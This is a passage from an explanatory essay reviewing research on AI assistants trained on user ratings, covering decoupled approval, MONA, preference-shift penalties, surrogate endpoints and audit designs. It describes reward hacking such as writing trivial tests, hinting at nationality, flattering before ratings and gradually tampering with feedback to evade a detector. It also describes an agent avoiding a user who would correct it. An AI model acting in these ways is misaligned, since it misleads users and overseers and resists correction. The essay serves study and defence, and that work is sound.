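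For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues also assume what they call stability, meaning that the delicate part is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. They test what happens with and without this assumption. In a simple game, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, and the short route earns 10 but has a person standing in it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent trained on the path-specific objective, with the person's position as the delicate part, takes the long route, but it takes the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident.

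In a simulated recommender system, users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences but did not stop it, and it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed users' preferences somewhat. Users who clicked also became more likely to return, and the researchers left this effect alone because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. A developer concerned about which users get asked would have to treat loyalty as delicate too.

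In practice, nobody can observe Z(ā) after taking a different action. Beyond a single step, developers generally can't determine these effects by experiment without further assumptions, so they would need a simulation of the user's mind or a rough substitute, such as holding Z at its present value.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't require simulating the user. Its opening example, much like the evening assistant, is a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. In their method, the user approves or disapproves of an action as a whole, including its long-term consequences. To separate the action the user judges from the action the system takes, the system draws two actions independently from its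 current policy at each step, carries out one and asks about the other. Training then uses the answer to adjust how likely the judged action is.

Suppose an assistant can either help the user, which the user would honestly rate 2, or charm the user, which the user would honestly rate 0. Charming also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to the next rating. Under ordinary training, charming gets 5 and helping gets 2, so the assistant learns to charm. Under decoupled training, the user is asked to rate an action chosen independently of the one the assistant took. If the assistant charms half the time, the good mood adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both actions. Helping then gets 4.5 and charming gets 2.5, so the honest difference of 2 points remains.

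This works because the glow affects all answers equally. Uesato and colleagues prove their results for this kind of tampering, but say the assumption is too strong for many real settings. The method fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise approval of themselves. If being charmed makes the user approve only of charm, helping gets 2 and charming gets an average of 2.5, so training favours charm. In this example, training still favours helping if the assistant already charms less than 40 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method could tolerate self-aggrandizing actions if they were rare enough.

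They tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and the feedback is stored in the positions of blocks that the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
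| Ordinary learning with tamper-proof feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval and decoupled figures are for policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly. With another algorithm, Q-learning, they were 26 and 12 per cent. Approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling produced the rest. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

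The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned the game with tamper-proof feedback, so it was unusually well informed. A person would have to judge advice the assistant never gave, including what its consequences would have been months later. If the assistant has gradually taught someone to value reassurance, they will also approve of it when asked in the abstract. Decoupling therefore handles passing moods better than lasting changes in a person's standards.

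### Penalties for shifting preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) target lasting changes in the preferences of people who use feeds of posts. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses that recommender. They compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust. One crude version of safe shifts assumes that preferences stay as they were at the start. Another uses "natural" shifts, the changes that would happen if the recommender picked posts at random.

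The recommender's reward is the sum of three scores, which measure how engaging the posts a user chooses are under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. In simulations, this reward lowered the score under current preferences from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the score under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and under natural preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users.

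Carroll and colleagues built these users so that a recommender would gain by manipulating them, and assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. Real people may change in more complicated ways. The penalty also leaves some incentive to manipulate. In the boiler example, if the user's standards would not have changed naturally, repairing the boiler scores 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 and lowering expectations scores 8 + 5 + 5 = 18. But doing both scores 10 + 7 + 7 = 24, so the assistant still gains 3 points by lowering expectations as well as repairing the boiler. The path-specific objective removes this gain.

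### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Lowering somebody's expectations usually takes time, and it pays off only if later ratings count towards the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose to break that connection. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. In MONA, an action's score is only

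immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where the overseer predicts how useful the action will be in the long run without observing what happens. The system can still make long-term plans, but only if they look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an ordinary agent may have a control incentive over all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. An assistant trained this way on evening ratings would gain nothing by lowering its user's expectations in March to get better ratings in June.

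One MONA experiment closely resembles tampering with standards. A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA gave a lower measured reward but better programs, even though both methods used the same feedback.

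The overseer must not base approval on results. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans using only its summaries. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this. But the hints returned when the overseer judged each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result.

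MONA keeps delayed outcomes out of the reward, so it conflicts with proposals to train on them, such as the follow-up surveys that Anderson and colleagues suggest. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their method with work by Liang and colleagues, who try to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an AI's advice. Judging advice by its consequences helps against flattery that only sounds good, but it gives the AI a reason to influence the consequences that the overseer will see.

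MONA also doesn't prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If each step is a day that ends with a rating, a compliment just before the rating can still raise it. Making each message a separate step would help, but the rating would then come in a later step, so an overseer would have to predict the value of every message instead. MONA may also make a system less capable, because the system can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and meant it for much more capable ones.

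### The therapy case

All four methods become harder to apply when help works partly by changing someone's judgement. Suppose a depressed user rates ordinary days at 2, partly because they notice only what went wrong. After a year of good therapy, they rate similar days at 6. They suffer less because they judge their days differently.

In the diagram, the user's standards now have arrows to both well-being and the rating. We want to keep the path that runs from the therapist through standards and well-being to the rating, and remove the one that goes from standards straight to the rating. The method of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt replaces the user's standards with what they would have been by default, which removes both paths and gives the therapist no credit for the most important part of the work.

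A developer could use the mathematics of path-specific effects to remove only the arrow from standards to the rating. But to calculate the result, the developer would need to know how much of the rise from 2 to 6 comes from better well-being and how much from more generous scoring, and a developer who could measure that would have little need for the rating.

A second user lives with a controlling partner and also rates most days at 2. An assistant gradually convinces this user that all relationships are like that, and the ratings rise to 6. The causal diagram and the ratings are the same as in the first case. Most people would call the first user's change recovery and the second's resignation, but that judgment relies on facts about depression and control that are in neither the diagram nor the ratings.

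### Which judgement should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. A person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what an AI does. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function. If no single policy is best under the reward functions of every θ the person could reach, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to choose which judgement counts.

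The main example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. He strongly objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it converts him, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new judgement. If the AI adds up the scores based on Bob's judgement at each moment, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third.

They compare eight objectives for such cases.

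| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's, at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's, at the end | Ignores everything they objected to earlier |
| Initial | The person's, at the start | Locks in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person's, as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving it |
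| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's, one step at a time | Allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every one the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

A rating collected every evening for a year is a real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human feedback to the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They class the path-specific objective and their own earlier penalties as natural-shifts objectives.

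Following a person's initial judgement can harm them, even though it looks like the safest way to respect them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one, even though it made him miserable.

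The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It allows only policies that every version of the person would judge at least as good as having no AI, and picks the best of those. Some therapy might qualify, since a patient could welcome it both before and after. But therapy would not qualify if the patient could see no point in it until it had worked.

Carroll and colleagues also show that the mathematics alone may not determine whether an influence is desirable. With the same numbers, the −100 could be Bob's opinion of a first session of exposure therapy for a phobia, and the +100 his opinion of later sessions, once the therapy has started to work. The influence would then look desirable. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because their model already assumes that we know exactly how Bob would judge everything in each state.

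### Can any baseline count as uninfluenced?

Several of these methods rely on how the person would have judged things without the AI's influence. Taken literally, no such judgement exists. Friends, advertisements and illness influence people all the time, and doing nothing also has consequences. Without an AI, a depressed person may become more depressed. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues described the ideal as a person who could see all available content and fully control how their preferences developed. Their practical substitute was random recommendations, though a feed of random posts also influences people.

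A fixed baseline can also give a system a reason to resist change. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that judge their plans by their current reward function. If such an agent foresees that a later change to that function would alter its behaviour, it may try to prevent the change. In their simulated example, the agent avoids the user who would correct it. An assistant committed to a depressed user's current standards might similarly steer the user away from a therapist. They also describe a version that ignores the effect of future changes on its own behaviour, so it has no reason to cause or prevent them. Another version uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, but someone has to decide what counts as harmless.

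A baseline is easier to defend as a trigger for human review than as a standard of correct judgement. If the evening ratings have risen by 3 points, but a reasonable estimate is that the user would have rated the same days only 1 point higher by their old standards, something has changed those standards and a person should find out what. The developer could give an assistant that books trains and writes letters no credit for the other 2 points, since changing people's standards is not part of its job, but in therapy that change may be the whole benefit.

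Changes can also be separated by how they came about. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) does this for language models' answers, with the aim that they respond to evidence but not to pressure, prestige or phrasing. In its test, a user disagrees with the model, and the same disagreement counts as evidence or as pressure depending only on how reliable the source is said to be. Applied to people, the idea would favour an assistant that helps a depressed user notice that friends did call back over one that simply repeats that everything is fine. But while Yang and Yeung can calculate how much the evidence should change a model's answer, no one can calculate how much it should change a person's view of how good their day was. Some good treatments also work more through practice and habit than through evidence.

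Therapists rely partly on consent. Patients usually agree in advance to try to change how they think, towards a goal they have discussed, and they can stop. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent a person's preferences about their own future preferences, and they suggest adding this. A user could then say they want to become less harsh on themselves but don't want to expect less of their landlord, and training could treat the two changes differently. The developer would have to record this before the assistant had spent months talking to the user. Even then, a severely depressed person may turn down a change they would later have been glad of.

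## Testing causal separation by experiment

Whatever the training method, someone still has to check whether the finished assistant raises ratings only by helping people. An auditor can start by randomly assigning users to the assistant or to an alternative, such as an older version or no assistant. Apart from chance, any difference in ratings between the groups then comes from the assistant. To tell how much of that difference is W and how much is M, the auditor also needs an assumption about how the policy, well-being and the rating are connected.

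### Separation and the Prentice criterion

In an audit, causal separation becomes a statistical condition. Among people whose lives are going equally well, ratings should not depend on which policy they had:

S is independent of the policy, given W.

Social scientists rely on the same condition when they run experiments on outcomes they cannot measure directly, such as authoritarianism. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, state it as a requirement that the treatment not affect measurement errors. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) likewise assumes that a treatment changes the recorded data only through the hidden outcome.

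Medical statisticians use a condition that looks similar but swaps S and W. Doctors who want to know whether a cancer drug prolongs life may have to wait years, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as the size of the tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that, among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome should not depend on the treatment. For the assistant, this would be:

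W is independent of the policy, given S.

*Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains that Prentice wanted a trial's test for an effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome.

The two conditions suit different kinds of signal. A mood rating is a result of well-being, and noise alone can make it fail the Prentice criterion. Suppose an honest assistant raises average well-being from 5 to 6, and the rating is well-being plus random noise. Well-being and the noise each have a variance of 1. A user who rates an evening 7 has an expected well-being of 6 without the assistant and 6.5 with it. Separation holds because the assistant affects the rating only through well-being, but the Prentice criterion fails because the same rating predicts different well-being with and without the assistant.

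Hours of sleep are a cause of well-being, so the two tests give the opposite results from those for ratings. If an assistant improves well-being only by getting people to sleep longer, the hours slept capture its whole effect, and the Prentice criterion can hold. Separation fails because, among people with equal well-being, those with the assistant will have slept longer on average. An auditor should therefore test ratings for separation and reserve the Prentice criterion for signals that contribute to well-being.

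### The surrogate paradox

Even a surrogate that predicts the outcome well can mislead. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

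A drug can do this by causing harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect. But *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose an assistant's surrogate is the number of evenings a month that users spend with friends. Half the users are lonely, and an extra evening adds 2 points to their well-being. The other half are exhausted, and an extra evening subtracts 1 point from theirs. On average, an extra evening adds half a point. Exhausted users are easier to persuade to go out, so the assistant adds three evenings for each of them, while each lonely user loses one. The average number of evenings rises by 1, but average well-being falls by 2.5 points.

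Short-term and long-term outcomes can also be correlated because they have a common cause. People with a lot of free time may use an app heavily both this week and next year, though this week's use doesn't cause next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden common causes can make a method overestimate long-term benefits, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. A review of reporting standards for medical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the Prentice criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

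### The surrogate index

Economists often want to combine several early measures to forecast a late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Surrogate Index* with two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and includes who received the treatment and their early measures, but not yet the late outcome. The second includes the early measures and the late outcome, but not who received the treatment. They use the second dataset to predict the late outcome from the early measures, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The treatment's effect on the index in the experiment then serves as an estimate of its effect on the late outcome.

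Suppose that, in the records, each extra weekly hour with friends predicts life satisfaction 0.3 points higher a year later, and each extra point of mood predicts it 0.2 points higher. If an assistant raises weekly time with friends by half an hour and mood by 0.6 points, its estimated effect on life satisfaction a year later is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.27 points.

The estimate is correct if assignment to the treatment is as good as random, the early measures together satisfy the Prentice criterion, and those measures predict the outcome equally well in the records and in the experiment. Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training programme in California. Using six quarters of data, they came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller. *Estimating long term treatment effects* compared the method's estimates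 with the results of nine long trials in development economics. The method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average.

Technology companies use simpler versions all the time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. The exceptions mostly concerned the quality of content. Facebook once switched off some of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

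Participants also agreed that a surrogate works only for the kind of experiment that produced it. One described a team that learns from past tests that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everybody a notification every seven days. This is a serious problem for AI training, because an assistant rewarded on a surrogate index would automatically search for such tricks. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

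Even a long experiment doesn't measure W. If researchers could observe treatment, surrogate and outcome for the same people, they could test the Prentice criterion. Athey and colleagues note that when no data set contains both the treatment and the outcome, the data can't refute the criterion. An auditor of well-being is in a worse position, since no data set contains W at all. Replacing W with life satisfaction a year later makes the calculation possible, but the result applies only to life satisfaction, which an assistant can also influence in other ways.

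### A hypothetical audit with two ratings

Even when W is hidden, an auditor can check for its effects. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) uses the idea that a treatment acting only through one hidden quantity must move all the measures of that quantity in fixed proportions. For example, if a better life raises one rating by 10 for every 8 it adds to another, that ratio should hold whatever made the life better. With two ratings, the test needs three groups of people.

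In a hypothetical test, an auditor randomly assigns users to the assistant, to a non-AI intervention that the auditor already trusts, such as a walking group, or to neither. Users rate their mood each evening. Relatives, who don't know which group the user is in, rate how the user seems to be doing. The developer has never trained on the relatives' ratings.

| Group | Effect on mood rating | Effect on relatives' rating | Relatives' effect ÷ mood effect |
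|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intervention | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0.8 |
| Assistant | +0.60 | +0.12 | 0.2 |

The assistant raises the mood rating more than the walking group does, but the two change the mood and relatives' ratings in different proportions, so they can't both be acting only through the same hidden quantity. Fu and Green use a trusted treatment to find the exchange rate between two measures. Here, a real improvement that raises the mood rating by 1 point raises the relatives' rating by 0.8. If only real change affects the relatives' rating, the assistant's real gain is 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15 points of mood, and the other 0.45 points are gaming.

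Every step of this calculation depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Estimated real gain (0.15 if all hold) |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted intervention raises mood ratings only through well-being | Half of the 0.5 is gratitude to the organisers | 0.075 |
| The assistant moves relatives only through well-being | It drafts cheerful messages to them, which account for 0.08 of the 0.12 | 0.05 |
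| Relatives notice both kinds of improvement equally well | The assistant eases worries at night, which relatives notice only a quarter as well | 0.60 |
| Each rating rises in steady proportion to well-being | Many users are already near the top of the slider | Could be higher or lower |
| Relatives don't know who has the assistant | They find out, distrust it and rate the user lower | Higher than 0.15 |
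| The groups stay comparable | Users whom the assistant has made miserable drop out, and so do their relatives | Lower than 0.15 |
| Users don't affect one another | A user passes on good advice to a friend who has no assistant | Probably higher than 0.15 |

The assumption about what relatives notice is the most troubling. If it fails as badly as in the table, all 0.6 points are real and the assistant has done nothing wrong. It can fail because well-being has several parts, and an intervention that improves a visible part will look better to relatives than one that improves a private part.

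VanderWeele and Vansteelandt found this kind of problem in the Satisfaction With Life Scale, using data from 12,135 people in the US Health and Retirement Study. Stronger agreement with four of the scale's five statements was associated with a 15 to 28 per cent lower risk of death over the next four years. The fifth statement, about wanting to change almost nothing if one could live one's life again, had little or no association with survival. Their test strongly rejected the idea that a single underlying quantity explained the results. No AI was involved and nobody had gamed the scale, so the auditor in the example should treat unequal proportions as a reason to investigate, ideally with a second trusted intervention whose benefits are as private as the assistant's.

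Equal proportions don't prove separation either. An assistant would also pass the test if it persuaded both users and relatives, in the usual ratio of 10 to 8, that things were going well. Fu and Green recommend collecting several measures with different weaknesses, which makes such a coincidence less likely. They also suggest checking whether the measures relate to one another in the same way in every group. If the assistant has changed what its users mean by a good day, their mood ratings may no longer relate to their other answers in the way everyone else's do.

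The estimate is also less precise than it looks. If each of the four effects has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the real gain runs from about 0.02 to 0.28. Standard errors that small require about 3,200 people in each group if ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points.

### Cutting the signal

An auditor with access to the system's inner workings can intervene on the coupling instead of comparing ratings. Sanyal (2026) did this in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* with a small artificial agent, similar to the coupled agents of Yoshida and Man, whose own need grows when its partner is short of energy. The agent finds food at one end of a corridor, and its partner waits at the other end, unable to fetch any. The planner scores only the agent's own predicted state and gives no bonus for the partner's welfare.

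With coupling, the agent fetched the food, carried it across and handed it over on the ninth of 18 steps. Sanyal then tried three "lesions", a term from brain research for damage to a particular part. A sham lesion follows the same procedure without doing any damage, to check that the procedure itself doesn't cause a change.

| Lesion | What the agent's coupling receives | Share of runs with helping | Partner's final energy |
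|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | The partner's true energy | 100% | 0.27 |
| Coupling off | Nothing | 0% | 0.02 |
| Shuffled partner | A wrong value for the partner's energy | 0% | 0.02 |

The shuffled lesion is the most informative. The agent still received a number through the same channel, but the number was wrong, and the agent stopped helping. So helping depended on accurate information about its partner, not just on receiving an extra input. The results are exact because nothing in the simulation is random, and 64 reruns gave identical outcomes. But Sanyal set the agent's rules by hand, and the agent does not learn, so the experiment demonstrates a method of testing but does not show what training would produce.

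An agent can also fail to help because it is unable to. When Sanyal made it harder for the agent to move and stay alive, it didn't help at any strength of coupling, because it couldn't rescue the partner in time. An auditor who tested an assistant only on problems it can't solve might wrongly conclude that it was indifferent.

An equivalent test for the evening assistant would replace its information about a user's mood with another user's. If it still treated everyone the same way, it would probably not be responding to each user's mood. The auditor could also ask the developer to retrain a copy on shuffled ratings, to see which habits the assistant had learned from the real ones.

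Such tests show that behaviour depends on the live signal, but not why. A wrong signal would change the behaviour of an assistant that comforts sad users, but also of one that flatters them whenever a low rating looks likely. In Sanyal's simulation this distinction doesn't matter, because the signal is the partner's true energy. To tell whether an assistant is trying to improve the user's well-being or just the rating, the auditor needs situations in which the two goals conflict.

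### When the person and the meter conflict

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, created a conflict of this kind for small agents learning to unlock doors and fetch objects in a grid world. Besides a reward for finishing the task, each agent had four artificial needs, relieved by actions such as seeing a new view or picking up an object. An automated search had chosen strengths for these needs that helped agents learn. Metoyer then retrained 20 agents with an extra action that set all the needs to zero without penalty, and 20 without it. Before collecting any data from the test, Metoyer publicly predicted that the extra action would make learning collapse.

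Averaged over the whole of training, agents completed the task in 83 per cent of episodes without the shortcut and 14 per cent with it. The second rate was lower than that of agents with no artificial needs. The same reward had earlier outperformed its three registered rivals on a task not used in the search. Neither the search nor that task included the shortcut, so good results on an unfamiliar task did not ensure good results when the shortcut was available. The agents in this test had access to the shortcut throughout training, so the result does not show how an already trained system behaves when one appears later.

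*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for language models in which several measurements can all be positive even though the desired result is missing. In the simplest dataset, short programs may or may not remove a diamond from a vault, and three checks test for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. In a fake success, a program takes the diamond, leaves a rock of equal hardness and rewrites the other two checks. A detector must tell real successes from fake ones in difficult cases, but it is given the right answers only for a "trusted" set of simple cases without tampering.

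One of the better methods relies on the fact that tampering often only partly succeeds. If two checks detect a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise such cases, then used it to look for tampering where all the checks agreed. It did best on a set of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, though it was far from perfect. On a set of computer programs that pass their tests but may be wrong, no method came close to matching a detector trained on the right answers.

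Researchers could apply the same idea to evenings that the user and the relatives rate differently, but nobody has a trusted set of evenings to start from. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into their examples, so their benchmark tests detectors and doesn't show which AI systems tamper.

A later paper, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), audits AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own supporting software, because a small act of tampering can persist and build up over many rounds. Earlier benchmarks, according to the paper, check whether an agent cheats on a single task, for example by switching off tests or falsifying results. An assistant that gradually shifts its user's standards would need a similar audit over time.

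Evaluations that measure something closer to well-being look mainly at single conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests chatbots for harmful social behaviour with prompts drawn from real users' conversations. The researchers continued 90 of these conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user, and found that a bad first reply predicted more bad replies. They say that studying effects such as attachment and dependence requires following real users over a long period. Anderson and colleagues want tests of whether repeated conversations increase regret or entrench a belief.

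None of these works tests an assistant trained on its users' own mood ratings, but an auditor could set up the conflict fairly easily. On randomly chosen days, the auditor tells the assistant that there will be no rating that evening. If its compliments at five to nine disappear on those days, it was giving them to raise the rating. If they continue, the result is ambiguous, because training may have made flattery a habit that no longer depends on an expected rating. The auditor therefore also needs cases in which the helpful action lowers the rating, such as mentioning the frightening bank statement. The assistant fails if it never mentions the statement, or if it does so on days without a rating but otherwise leaves it until the next day.

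### Rare harm and sample size

Prepared test cases cover only the conflicts an auditor has thought of, so a trial with real users is still necessary. The auditor should keep each user on one policy throughout the trial, since any change the assistant makes to a user's standards carries over to the next day. The choice of what to randomise also matters. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that an updated report on the four-week ChatGPT trial from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found no significant effects of the features researchers had assigned. Heavier users did fare worse, but they had chosen how much to chat.

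A trial of that size, with about 1,000 people, could easily miss serious harm to a few. Suppose a new policy lowers well-being by 2 points for 2 per cent of users and leaves everybody else as they were. Suppose also that the auditor has a trustworthy measure with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average falls by 0.04 points, or 0.02 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

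15.7 / (effect in standard deviations)².

Detecting an effect of 0.02 requires about 39,000 people per group. With 500 per group, the chance of a significant result is about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the policy harmed nobody.

Knowing where to look changes these numbers enormously.

| What the auditor knows beforehand | Effect among the people compared (standard deviations) | People compared per group | People recruited per group |
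|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| A group of 10% that contains all the vulnerable users | 0.2 | 390 | 3,900 |
| Exactly which 2% are vulnerable | 1 | 16 | 800 |

A large sample also won't reveal harm to some people if small gains for everyone else outweigh it in the average. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) similarly argues that, in medicine, a surrogate can satisfy the Prentice criterion while the treatment harms particular individuals, because the criterion describes whole populations.

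Searching through many subgroups creates false alarms. If an auditor compares 20 independent subgroups at the 5 per cent level, and the policy harms nobody, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference. The usual remedy is to name the subgroups in advance, or to search for them in half the data and test them in the other half. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that short trials over-represent very active users and can miss people who don't use the product during the trial.

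Reading conversations requires a much smaller sample of users than measuring outcomes does. If an assistant targets 2 per cent of users for manipulation, a random sample of 149 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If reviewers recognise the manipulation only half the time, they need a sample of 299 to have the same chance of detecting a case. Language models can do much of this reading, but Williams and colleagues found that they sometimes missed subtle manipulation, such as talking a user out of a booking.

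Williams and colleagues also compared a chatbot's replies to two simulated users who differed only in their described character. One was easily led and the other made independent decisions. If the chatbot encourages a harmful plan for one user but advises the other against the same plan, the auditor has direct evidence of targeting. The auditor can repeat the comparison thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. The difficulty is choosing which traits to vary, and an outside auditor would need access to the training conversations to find the cues that affect the chatbot's replies.

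## Keeping some measurements out of training

The relatives' ratings in the hypothetical audit were useful because the developer had never trained on them, which made them a held-out channel. Machine-learning researchers routinely keep back some data to test a finished model, but those data usually come from the same source as the training data. A second batch of evening ratings would go up with flattery just as the first did, so an audit of well-being needs a different kind of measurement. It has to meet three conditions:

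1. Relevance: changes in people's well-being move the channel.
2. Independence: its errors are unrelated to the errors in the channels used for training, so whatever inflates the evening rating leaves it alone.
3. Isolation: nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between versions of the system.

Measures that are both relevant to well-being and independent of those used in training are hard to find. The measures closest to well-being are mostly people's own reports, and self-reports tend to share the same errors.

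### Two channels with the same weakness

Suppose the developer trains on the evening rating and keeps back a question that users answer the next morning, "How was yesterday?" Training then raises the evening rating by 2 points through flattery alone. Let ρ be the correlation between the two channels' errors across the things the assistant might do. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large, the morning answer should rise by about

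ρ × 2.

If ρ = 0.8, the held-out measure rises by 1.6 points, and the developer concludes that four fifths of the gain is real, although none of it is. If ρ = 0.1, the measure rises by only 0.2 points, which should alarm the developer.

More channels of the same kind hardly help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study groups of AI judges, and their formula also applies to well-being channels. If J channels each have an error variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

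σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The group is therefore worth only J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent channels.

| Channels averaged | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Agreement between channels doesn't show that they are accurate either. If three judges all give a reply 8 out of 10, the reply may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such a shared error from the judges' scores alone, without outside evidence, which they call an anchor. But an anchor has errors too, and an auditor who treats a single anchor as the truth will mistake its errors for a fault that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge.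 Well-being has no exact check, but some concrete outcomes do, such as whether a landlord repaired a boiler.

### What ensembles of reward models can do

The best experimental evidence on shared errors comes from reward-model ensembles, in which several reward models score each reply. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" model stood in for human judges. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

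mean − λ × variance.

Suppose the five models give a strange reply 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, and all give an ordinary one 6. The mean favours the strange reply, by 7 to 6. The lowest score favours the ordinary one, by 6 to 3, and so does the penalised mean with λ = 0.5, by 6 to 5. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula,

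combined score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score.

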